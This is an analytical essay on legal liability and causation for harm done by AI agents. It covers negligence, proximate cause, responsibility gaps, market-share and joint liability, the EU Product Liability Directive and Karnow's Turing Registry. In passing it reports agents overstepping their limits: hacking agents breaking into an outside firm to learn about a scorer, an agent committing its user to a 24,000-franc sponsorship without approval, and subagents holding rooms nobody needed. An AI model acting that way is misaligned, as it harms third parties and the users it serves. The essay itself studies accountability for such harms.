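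A company that runs thousands of agents is largely responsible for delegating more than it can check. It decides how many agents to run, what they can access and how many people check them, so it can reduce the risk even if it can't check every action. Competition doesn't excuse it, just as a haulage firm is still responsible for its own exhausted drivers when its rivals let theirs work without sleep. Making the company pay for harm would also remove part of the advantage of checking less.

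The argument is weaker against an employee whose job is to approve what agents propose. An ITPro interviewee warns that reviewers given a long queue and little explanation will click through it, then take the blame for decisions the system effectively made. If a reviewer has five seconds per request, the person who set up the queue made a more important choice than the reviewer did. Ana is in between, because she chose to use an assistant but may have had no way to set a limit or see how many rooms it was holding. How closely the law expects someone in her position to supervise an agent is a question about negligence.

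Delegators can also be held to account only after somebody has identified them, and holding them to account doesn't establish what their agents caused. Even if all fifteen travellers came forward and accepted responsibility for their assistants, the wedding party couldn't name one request that filled the hotel.

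## Foreseeability, blame and legal cause

A court could still let the wedding party's claim proceed by accepting that all fifteen requests helped fill the hotel. Some American courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which can cover cases where the but-for test fails. The travellers, the suppliers of their assistants, the model developers and the booking platform might all count as causes in fact under this test. The court would then have to decide which of them, if any, should pay.

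### Choosing among the causes

The list of causes can grow quickly. In Karnow's example, a match factory explodes after oxygen leaks into the testing room. Someone hurt in the explosion could sue the person with the match, but Karnow also lists the supplier of the inert gas, the architect and builders, the company that runs the plant, and the officials who knew about it and did nothing.

A court chooses the proximate cause among them mainly by asking who should have foreseen an explosion and could have prevented it. The worker who lit the match had probably lit thousands before without trouble. If a technician skipped a check of the seals, the technician's employer is a much better candidate, because the seals are there to keep oxygen out.

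Lawyers have long disagreed about what proximate cause is. According to *Proximate Cause Explained*, formalists think the term means what people ordinarily mean by "cause", so a court can discover it by examining what happened. Legal realists think that judges are really deciding who ought to be responsible. Two of them, William Prosser and W. Page Keeton, preferred the name "responsible cause". Karnow is close to the realists, since he describes proximate cause as a way for courts to carry out public policy. If the realists are right, even a perfect trace of every agent in the hotel case wouldn't be enough to identify the proximate cause.

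Foreseeability also depends on what a reasonable person would have expected, not what the defendant actually expected. Reasonable expectations change as people get used to a technology. Karnow mentions that former US president Jimmy Carter was surprised when other people recorded a call he had made over an unsecured radio link. Few politicians could claim to be surprised by that now. Similarly, a company that tested hacking agents in 2025 might have had some excuse for not expecting them to attack an outside firm, but that excuse is hard to believe after the Hugging Face attack.

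### Karnow's comparison with storms

A superseding cause is a later event that frees a careless person from liability. Whether an event counts as one depends on whether it was foreseeable. In one of Karnow's examples, a contractor builds a weak foundation, an earthquake shakes the building, and a loose brick kills a pedestrian. If a court thinks nobody could reasonably have foreseen the earthquake, the contractor doesn't have to pay. If earthquakes are common in the area, the contractor probably does.

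The intervening event can be a person's act. Karnow cites a case in which a manufacturer's negligence made possible a computer error that led to a criminal's early release from prison. The criminal then assaulted someone, and the court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable because the assault was only remotely foreseeable. In another case, a court refused to hold McDonald's liable for a mass shooting at one of its restaurants.

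Karnow used the McDonald's case to support his claim that courts should treat an agent's unforeseen decisions like unexpected storms. If we don't blame a company for a gunman's attack that nobody could have predicted, he argued, we shouldn't blame people for the unpredictable pathologies of their machines. Someone harmed by the software could not sue it either, because a program is not a legal person and has no money. Karnow knew the public would not accept this for long, because programs, unlike tornadoes, are made by people, so he proposed a compensation scheme.

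Later writers have made similar suggestions. Kowert (2017), in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, reports the view that a learning system's experiences could make its behaviour so unpredictable that courts might treat it as a superseding cause. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, thinks that harm caused by a machine can look like the work of nature under traditional rules. If the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned and on changing surroundings, the harm may seem to come from an input it encountered rather than from careless design or use.

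Unlike a storm or an earthquake, an agent acts because a deployer started it and gave it access to other people's systems. Deployers often choose an agent because it can do things that nobody has planned in detail. It would be odd to excuse them from paying for the damage because the agent was unpredictable, when that unpredictability made it worth buying.

### The kind of harm and how it happens

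Courts also reply more directly that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, puts this in terms of risk in section 29, under which, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain, people who carelessly cause physical harm are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. Section 34 applies the same rule when a force of nature or somebody else's independent act also contributed. A casebook that Kowert cites has a similar test, under which the injury must be among the "array of risks" that made the conduct negligent.

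Under this approach, a court asks what the defendant should have guarded against and whether that is what happened. It doesn't have to decide whether an agent's decision was more like a natural event or a deliberate human act.

Two British decisions show how foreseeability affects liability. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The judges thought a reasonable person would have foreseen oil fouling the wharf but not a fire, so those responsible for the ship did not have to pay for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The claim succeeded because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

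Both cases involved an unexpected fire, and the results differed because the judges described the harm differently. No rule sets how broad the description should be. A defendant will say that nobody could have foreseen fifteen subagents each trying to hold ten rooms in one hotel on the same weekend. The claimant will say that everyone knows software goes wrong. Karnow was right to reject the claimant's description, because it would make every computer failure foreseeable. But the defendant's description would excuse almost anyone, since every accident is unique if we describe it in enough detail.

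A sensible description names the danger that a careful person in the defendant's position would have tried to prevent. In the hotel case, that is the danger of agents holding rooms that nobody needs, so that other guests can't book them. The parties then look quite different from one another:

| Party | What it may have done carelessly | Whether the loss was one of the dangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
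| Ana | Probably nothing, since she asked for one room | No careless act to start from |
| Supplier of her assistant | Set no limit on how many rooms a subagent could hold | Yes, because spare holds keep other guests out |
| Developer of the language model | Released a model that tends to book too much, if it should have known this | Perhaps, though it didn't choose to put the model to work booking hotels |
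| Booking platform | Let every traveller hold ten rooms | Yes, because a limit on holds exists to prevent this |

On Karnow's view, none of the four parties would be liable, because the subagents' unexpected decisions came between the parties' actions and the full hotel. On the other view, the supplier and the platform are plausible defendants.

The supplier still has a reasonable argument, because ten rooms in a hotel of 120 leave 110 for everyone else. The strength of that argument depends on how many people use its assistant. A supplier whose assistant makes thousands of bookings a week should expect some of its spare holds to be at hotels that are nearly full, or several to be at the same hotel. A supplier with fifty customers could more easily argue that it did not foresee a shortage of rooms and had no reason to.

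Even if the wedding party won this argument, it might lose the case, because many courts do not let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence, however foreseeable, and the two sections of the Restatement deal with physical harm. This obstacle would be smaller if a wedding guest had been turned away from the full hotel and got frostbite, but it would be less clear that frostbite was one of the dangers of holding spare rooms.

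### Many hands

Philosophers and political scientists have a similar dispute about moral blame. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson held officials responsible if their acts or omissions were among the causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

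Thompson did not conclude that nobody is to blame, but he objected to blaming only the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and to blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets each member off too easily. He also rejected the general excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. Each of the fifteen travellers could say something similar about the full hotel, and it seems a poor moral excuse even where the but-for test supports it.

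In 1996, the year of Karnow's article, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*:

- **Many hands.** Several teams or companies build a system, and each is responsible for only a small part of it.
- **Bugs.** People regard errors in software as inevitable, so they don't ask whether somebody should have prevented a particular one.
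- **Blaming the computer.** An employee says that the computer made a mistake, and the customer stops looking for a person who did.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim the rights of owners but use licences to disclaim responsibility for what their products do.

All four of Nissenbaum's barriers apply to agents. A clerk who would once have said "the computer is down" can now say "the agent decided", which sounds even more like an explanation. Apart from the number of people involved, the barriers come largely from habits and business practices that can change. Nissenbaum called for clearer standards of care and for making producers pay for harm without proof of fault. Karnow thought pathologies were unavoidable in any agent worth having. On Nissenbaum's account, that belief could itself become a barrier, because people who think a failure was inevitable have little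 reason to ask who could have stopped it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that machines which learn cause a deeper problem than large organisations do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and have enough control to change it.
2. A machine that learns from experience develops behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or fully control.
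3. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't take the blame in their place.

Nobody is then responsible for some of the harm. Matthias thought that society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and that stopping was unrealistic.

The problem of many hands can arise even when everyone involved knew what they were doing, whereas Matthias's problem can arise with only one person and one machine. The hotel case has some of both, since many companies contributed and perhaps none of them expected the subagents to try to book ten rooms.

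The second premise is partly out of date, because most current agents don't rewrite themselves while in use the way Matthias imagined. They are still hard to predict, but a supplier can run the same model a thousand times before selling it and so learn a lot about how often the agent does something harmful, even if the supplier can't predict when it will.

### Objections to the gap, and the replies

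In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. In his view, responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts. We may want somebody to explain what happened, apologise, pay or behave better in future, and these demands don't all require the person to have predicted the harm. An airline can explain and correct a fault that surprised its engineers. Tigard thinks the practice can even extend to machines in some ways, for example when we correct their behaviour.

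Peter Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he asks people who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they matter. If the concern is that victims will go uncompensated or that companies will become careless, lawmakers can make companies pay whether or not anyone deserves blame. That is a good answer to those practical concerns, but it won't satisfy a bereaved parent who wants to know who did wrong. There may sometimes be no truthful answer to that question.

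Other critics focus on the choices people make before an agent acts. AIhub distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it can act without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers in the Kantian tradition call a person autonomous if they can live by principles they have thought about and accepted. No current AI system is autonomous in the Kantian sense. A company that attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from its own decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

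This seems right, and it weakens Matthias's first premise. Someone who knowingly releases something unpredictable still decides to release it, and may also choose where and with what safeguards. We blame a driver who closes his eyes on a busy road even though he can't predict whom he will hit.

But tracing harm to a human decision doesn't show that the right person is being held responsible. *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) distinguishes two gaps in responsibility. The first closes when we can trace an outcome to a person. The second stays open if that person never exercised judgement about the aims and standards behind the decision, and blaming them is then closer to scapegoating. A reviewer with five seconds for each request is in this position, and JOLT Digest calls such a human operator a "liability sponge".

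In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider finds that people are involved at every step of making AI, from choosing the data to testing and tuning the system, but that someone harmed by an unsafe product has very few legal options. Showing that humans were in control can therefore still leave the victim with nobody to sue successfully.

In the hotel case, Ana can be traced but never thought about ten rooms, so blaming her would leave the second gap open. It makes more sense to blame the supplier, even if none of its staff thought about the number either, because negligence includes failing to think of something that a reasonable person would have thought of. The law therefore doesn't need the actual knowledge that Matthias's first premise seems to require, and the gap is smaller in law than in his argument. The gap remains when everybody took reasonable care and the harm came from how their agents'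 actions combined. Nobody did anything wrong in that case, so it isn't obvious that we should want someone to blame.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability rules are suitable for AI, partly because victims find it hard to trace harm to particular design choices and because many parties share responsibility.

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund him. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

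In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision supports the view that companies are responsible for their agents, and people often cite it as proof. But it comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to decide. Moffatt had a screenshot, the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website, and he bought the ticket because of its false answer. The tribunal didn't need to know how the software had produced that answer. The decision wouldn't help the wedding party, which never dealt with any of the assistants.

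### Treating agents like employees

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Huberman wants to extend it to machines, so that whoever deploys an autonomous machine pays for the wrongful harm it causes in the course of its deployment. The deployer would be liable even without having foreseen the machine's decision, just as a delivery company can be liable without having foreseen which of its drivers would run a red light.

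Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Huberman therefore proposes treating machines as a new category, legal agents that are not legal persons. A court would judge the machine's behaviour as if it had duties, then hold the deployer liable for any breach. He prefers this to treating autonomous machines as abnormally dangerous, like explosives, because some, such as self-driving cars, will probably be safer than the people they replace.

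Gervais and Nay have suggested five factors for judging when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. According to the American law firm Jones Walker, the factors are how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers designed it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its deployer used it. No court has adopted them as a test.

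Keating, a law professor interviewed by USC Gould, mentions the older rule that if your cow wanders onto a neighbour's land and eats the grass, you pay. He doubts it is clear how this rule would work for self-driving cars, where the responsible party might be the manufacturer, the owner or somebody else. Lawmakers can settle this in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, according to the think tank interface, moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the car is autonomous enough.

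Vicarious liability would help a victim who knows which agent did the damage, because it avoids the problem of foreseeability and puts the cost on a company that can usually pay. But the victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm and identify its deployer. In the hotel case, the court would also have to decide whether holding ten rooms was wrongful at all. The platform's rules allowed it, and a human assistant who did the same would be inconsiderate but usually wouldn't have to compensate strangers for it.

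### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 explicitly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, as *Acting with AI* explains. The governor approved the bill in October 2025.

This rules out the plainest version of Karnow's storm defence, in which a company's only argument is that its agent acted on its own. The act does not specify who should pay. The claimant still has to prove causation, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The defendant's lawyer could therefore drop the word "autonomous" and argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm. How far this version of the defence succeeds will depend on how broadly judges describe the harm.

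In the hotel case, AB 316 would rightly stop the supplier of Ana's assistant from defending itself by saying that the subagent had chosen ten rooms by itself. The supplier could still argue that the hotel would have filled up without its subagent, and AB 316 doesn't make it any easier to prove otherwise.

### Herbosch's comparison with medicine

Some scholars think the remaining problems are familiar. Herbosch, who wants targeted refinements to tort law, compares AI with medical malpractice. When a doctor treats a patient badly and the patient gets worse, it is often unclear whether good treatment would have helped. Courts have found ways to deal with this uncertainty, and Herbosch thinks they can use similar solutions for AI.

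He also suggests that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law distinguishes design defects, which affect every copy of a product, from manufacturing defects, which occur when an individual copy is made incorrectly. Inadequate data don't fit neatly into either category, because all copies of a model share them but nobody designed the model to have them. Treating them as a manufacturing defect could still make cases easier to win, because claimants usually don't have to show that the maker was careless when a defect is of this kind.

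Of the academic proposals here, the comparison with medicine comes closest to dealing with proof. Some American courts award damages for a lost chance of survival, even if the patient would probably have died anyway. A similar rule could help someone whose bank account was more likely to be robbed because an agent didn't run the checks it was assigned. But the rule assumes that the victim can identify the equivalent of the doctor and has something like a medical record. It also wouldn't help in the hotel case, because no single request changed the wedding party's chance of getting rooms.

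### Reading the log for the point of departure

*Acting with AI*, a paper from June 2026, looks for the point at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised. One of its examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay that. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

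To judge a case like this, a court would read the log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a recorded chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal with the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected other people, without asking for confirmation?

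In the Davos case, Heyneman set the goal but never approved the sponsorship that the agent arranged to reach it. The paper compares him to a client who tells an independent contractor what they want but leaves the methods to the contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for those methods. Liability would fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for approval.

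The paper compares an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it to an employee who abandons a delivery to run a personal errand. Lawyers call a serious departure like this a frolic, and the employer is not liable for it. In the paper's analogy, the user is likewise not liable, and the developer is liable for having designed a product that could stray from its task.

The comparison with contractors is a little strained. A human contractor who uses dangerous methods is liable for them, whereas the developer in the paper is more like the shop that sold the contractor tools. The rule also seems to reward users for paying no attention, because they face less risk of liability the less they control the method. The paper partly addresses this by allowing a larger share of the fault to fall on a user who knowingly gave an agent broad authority.

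This approach is mostly about whom to blame, but it deals with proof more than most approaches do. It would require developers or deployers to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a court could hold missing or incomplete logs against whoever controlled them. One acknowledged problem is that the company most likely to be sued also controls the main evidence. The approach also works much better with one user and one agent than with many of each. An investigator could easily answer all four questions from Ana's log and trace the blame to her supplier, which never made the subagent ask before holding nine extra rooms. But investigators could use fourteen other logs to blame those users' suppliers in the same way, and none of the logs would show whose hold made the difference.

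### Hilbert's five layers

A more ambitious proposal is Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, which appeared in the journal PNAS. Hilbert argues that a machine-learning system always contains human intentions, because somebody has to choose what it should optimise before it can learn anything. He divides the human choices into five layers:

| Layer | The choice | Who usually makes it |
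| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | What the system should optimise | Investors and developers |
| 1 | The training data, and the feedback that shapes its behaviour | Developers |
| 2 | Where to use it, for whom and with what safeguards | Providers and deployers |
| 3 | What to ask it to do | Users |
| 4 | Whether to watch for harm afterwards and correct it | Users and operators |

At each layer, a court would ask whether the choice was the party's own conduct, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large the party's share of the responsibility should be. A party is more responsible the more specifically it intended the result.

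Hilbert explains this with dice. A company that sells a die with the same number on every side has chosen the result, while a company that sells a fair die has chosen only the odds but is still responsible for them. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage, which happens in about 0.08% of sets of five rolls (his figure of 0.01% is right for one particular number). The company can't predict when this will happen, but it can work out how often, so it should warn its customers or sell a safer die. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides, and its developer has influenced how likely each side is to come up.

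This is a good reply to Karnow and Matthias, because it shows how a company can be responsible for a risk without predicting any particular result. It is less convincing as a way of narrowing down the causes. Hilbert says that the chain of human intention never breaks, but everybody who helped to make or use an agent intended something, so a court still has to decide whose choice mattered most.

The courts have also done less than he suggests. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a case about software that screens job applicants, the court only allowed the claim to go forward, and it treated the software company as the possible agent of the employers who used its product. He describes the case as one in which a court held a company liable for an AI system acting as its agent, but the court had not decided liability, and it did not set a rule that deployers are liable for whatever their software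 does.

Hilbert admits that his framework isn't enough to solve the problem of proof. When one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, a victim will struggle to prove how much each contributed. The victim may also be unable to show which design choice in a huge model led to the harm. Hilbert would fill these gaps with rules used for pollution, vaccines and nuclear power, some of which shift the burden of proof or pay victims from a common fund. Without such rules, the five layers help a court divide the blame only once it knows who did what.

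The layers work well for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI built the model, designed the test and was responsible for supervising it, so nearly every layer leads to the same company. In the hotel case, the layers are spread over perhaps three model developers, up to fifteen suppliers and fifteen travellers. The booking platform doesn't fit into any layer. It neither built nor used the assistants, so its decision to let each traveller hold ten rooms isn't a choice about an AI system.

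## Compensating victims when the causer cannot be found

The wedding party may care more about recovering its $30,000 than about who was to blame. Courts and lawmakers have sometimes helped victims in this position by reducing what they must prove. All of these schemes still require some tracing, from almost none for some public funds to nearly complete tracing under a rule that California's highest court adopted in 1948.

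### Two hunters and one pellet

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail with Charles Summers carelessly fired in his direction, and a pellet hit his eye. Both had used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. A victim normally has to show that a particular person probably caused the injury. Each man was only 50% likely to have caused this one, so under that rule Summers would have lost against both. The court instead required each man to prove that his shot had not done it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

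Karnow cites the case as an example of courts assigning responsibility when they know only that someone was the actual cause. One of the court's reasons was that defendants usually know more than the victim about what happened. That reason is stronger for companies with agents than for the hunters, because a company can keep a trace that clears it. A company that has to prove its innocence has a good reason to keep one.

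But the rule in *Summers* shifts the burden of proof only onto people who were careless. One of the forty client firms that shared the wholesaler's login had an agent that changed the prices, and the other 39 may have done nothing wrong. Each firm has a 2.5% chance of being the one whose agent did it, and it would be harsh to make all of them pay because they can't prove their agents didn't. If the wholesaler could show that three of the firms had carelessly let their agents change other people's prices, and that one of those agents must have done it, the case would be much closer to *Summers*.

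The rule doesn't help in the hotel case, because we already know which accounts held the rooms. Each traveller could also easily meet the burden by using the but-for test.

### Paying by market share

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court dealt with a much larger group of suspects. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES. After so many years, Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills.

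The court allowed her to sue a group of makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 20% of sales would pay 20% of the damages in every such case. It would pay too much in some cases and too little in others, but over many cases its payments would roughly match the harm its pills had done.

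Dividing damages by market share works only if the companies' products are about equally dangerous. The makers of the drug DES used the same formula, but booking assistants can differ in their models, instructions and permissions. Suppose one supplier handles 90% of bookings and causes harm in one of every 10,000, while a careless rival handles the other 10% and causes harm in one of every 100. The rival would cause about 92% of the harm but pay only 10% of the damages.

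It's also hard to define the market. A supplier's share could be its share of subscriptions, revenue or bookings, and an agent that somebody runs at home on a free model may have no sales at all. A court could use a platform's log to count each supplier's bookings, but a log that shows which supplier's agent made each booking might already identify the agent that caused the harm.

In lawsuits over the drug DES, some courts divided liability among manufacturers by market share because victims could not tell whose pills had harmed them. Software agents most resemble DES when many of them run on the same model and share a flaw. But one developer made that model, so the victim can sue the developer without dividing liability by market share.

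### Strict and joint liability

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so less tracing is needed. If a company must pay for whatever harm its agents cause, someone still has to identify the company, but the victim doesn't have to find out which agent made the mistake or why. Hugging Face, for example, would have needed to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what damage they did, but not why they tried to learn about the scorer.

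Strict liability also doesn't change what counts as a cause. Suppose a court gets past that problem in the hotel case by accepting that all fifteen requests contributed to the loss, and holds the fifteen principals liable. It can't use their degrees of responsibility as shares, because those add up to more than the whole loss. The simplest solution is to divide the loss equally:

$30,000 ÷ 15 = $2,000 each

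Now suppose nobody can find six of the fifteen. Under several liability, each person owes only their own share, so the other nine pay $18,000 in total and the wedding party loses the remaining $12,000.

Under joint liability, each person owes the victim the full amount. The wedding party could collect all $30,000 from Ana, who could then ask the others to contribute. If all nine can pay, each ends up paying about $3,333. The risk that one of them has disappeared or gone bankrupt therefore falls on the others instead of the victim.

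Joint liability is hard on a person who contributed little, so many American states have restricted it. It also puts people who can be identified at a financial disadvantage, which matters more with agents. If Ana's supplier keeps good records and the others don't, she could be the only principal anyone finds, and she would pay $30,000. The six who can't be found pay nothing under either rule, so a supplier's careful record-keeping could leave its customers worse off.

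A third possibility is to make the booking platform pay the shares of any account holders it can't identify:

| Rule | Each of the nine pays | Platform pays | Wedding party receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate liability | $2,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Joint liability | $3,333 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Separate liability, with the platform covering missing principals | $2,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |

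The third rule seems the fairest, because the platform decides which agents to let in. It could avoid the cost by asking them for identity credentials, which would also make the next case easier to trace. A platform could still let anonymous agents book rooms, but it would bear the risk.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has adopted a similar rule for online shops. Under its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an online platform can in some circumstances be liable for a defective product if it fails to name the supplier, or another responsible business in the EU, within a month (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). The rule covers platforms that help to sell products, so it could apply to an app store that sells booking assistants, but probably not to a platform where the assistants only book rooms.

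The directive replaces a law from 1985 and treats software as a product, even if customers use it only over the internet. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it. Someone harmed by a hobbyist's copy of OpenClaw might therefore have nobody to sue under these rules.

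Liability is strict, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
2. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
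3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is so technical that proof is still excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

Suppose a family asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and their photographs disappear a few minutes later. Only the supplier has the trace. Under the old rules, the family might have had to explain what went wrong inside software they couldn't see. Now the supplier has to hand over the trace or face the presumption that its product was defective. The directive also covers the destruction of private data, so the family can claim for the loss of their photographs.

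The disclosure rule has a weakness, because a court can only order a company to hand over evidence it has. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), a defendant under the German version may have to compile new documents from information it already holds, but a supplier that never saved the trace has nothing to compile. The family could then fall back on the presumption for technical cases, which requires more of them than the presumption for refusing to disclose.

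Germany's parliament also extended disclosure to third parties, which could include a model's developer or a tool provider. That would help when records are split between companies. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption that the defendant's product was defective. The claimant must also have sued somebody already, so the rule doesn't help find the first defendant.

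The directive would do little for the wedding party, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost bookings. Even if it did, each supplier could try to disprove the presumption of causation, which concerns a defect in a particular product, by pointing to the other fourteen assistants.

### Which countries are ready

The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. Germany published its act on 27 October. At about the same time, Spain was still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which describes progress across the EU as uneven. If a country misses the deadline, its residents generally can't rely on the directive in a case against a private company,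 because a directive is addressed to governments.

The old and new rules will both apply for about ten years. An assistant that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. Britain, which has left the EU, is only considering a similar change. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 and expects to publish a final report in late 2027.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases about carelessness, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output. Because the Product Liability Directive mainly covers companies that make and sell products, victims still have to rely on national law when a business carelessly uses an agent that another company made.

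### Karnow's Turing Registry

Karnow thought that courts would fail whatever they presumed, so he proposed paying victims without a lawsuit about who was at fault. He called his scheme the Turing Registry, a name he took from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. It would work like this:

1. **A developer submits an agent.** The Registry asks what the agent can decide without supervision, how readily it obeys remote instructions, and how quickly it shuts itself down after entering another network.
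2. **The Registry sets a premium.** The more freedom and intelligence the agent has, the more its developer pays. An agent that could interact with a power grid would cost far more to certify than one that stays within the travel business.
3. **The agent receives an encrypted certificate.** Airlines, hotels and other sites agree to admit only certified agents, so developers have little choice but to join.
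4. **Every message carries a tag.** Because agents might rewrite themselves, sites would check the tags on messages instead of the agents that sent them.
5. **The Registry pays for damage.** It needs to establish only that a certified agent was a cause in fact. Nobody has to prove carelessness or proximate cause.

He compared the tag to a part of a virus's genetic sequence that stays the same while the rest mutates. A site would not need to know which program had sent a message, as long as the tag was valid.

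Karnow distinguished his scheme from ordinary insurance, where payment often depends on proximate cause. Liability insurance pays only when somebody has a valid legal claim against the customer. Even broad policies for a customer's own losses exclude some causes, so customers and insurers go to court over whether an excluded cause was the proximate cause of the loss.

### Would the Registry pay for the hotel?

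Cause in fact is still a problem in the hotel case, but it is easier to solve for a pool than for a single defendant. The Registry can ask what would have happened without any of the certified agents, instead of deciding whether Ana's request made a difference. Without the fifteen subagents, the hotel would have had plenty of free rooms, so together they are a but-for cause. If all fifteen are certified, the Registry can pay without choosing among them.

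But since it takes four requests to change the outcome, the Registry could refuse to pay if fewer than four of the subagents are certified. A scheme that covers only a few of the agents in a market could therefore fail precisely when many agents cause harm together. Karnow hoped to avoid this by having sites refuse uncertified agents.

The wedding party might still get nothing, because Karnow designed the Registry mainly for the sites that admit agents, here the platform and the hotel. He admitted that it might not pay people outside the network, such as an airport's neighbours if Alef takes their electricity. He expected this problem to shrink as networks spread, but the couple would be outsiders however far they spread.

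Karnow also suggested that the Registry could limit its costs by paying only for "immediate" effects. But whether an effect is immediate is very close to the question courts ask about proximate cause, which he had promised to avoid. A hotel's lawyers could argue for years about whether empty rooms in January are an immediate effect of false bookings in December. Karnow expected such disputes to be ordinary contract cases, and they may be simpler than arguments about who was careless.

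### Who still has a reason to be careful

A pool can also make companies less careful, because each pays only part of the cost of its own mistakes. Suppose 100 suppliers contribute equally, each supplier's assistant causes $2,000 in losses a year, and each supplier could prevent those losses by spending $500 to limit room holds. A supplier that had to pay for its own losses would spend the $500. In the pool, spending it reduces the supplier's own contribution by only $20, so the supplier has little reason to do it.

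Karnow's premiums partly solve this, since they would depend on how much supervision an agent has. But he mostly based them on the agent's intelligence, which can be a poor guide to risk. Ana's subagent needed very little intelligence to do what it did. Premiums would make more sense if they were lower for an assistant with a limit on its holds and higher for one with a history of claims.

Setting the right price also requires losses to be reasonably predictable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a claim each year. If the chances are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and will almost never see fewer than 70 or more than 130. But if the agents all run on the same model, and the risk is instead a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw makes every agent cause a claim, it will have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims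 in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case. Most popular agents run on a few families of models, so the second case is closer to reality.

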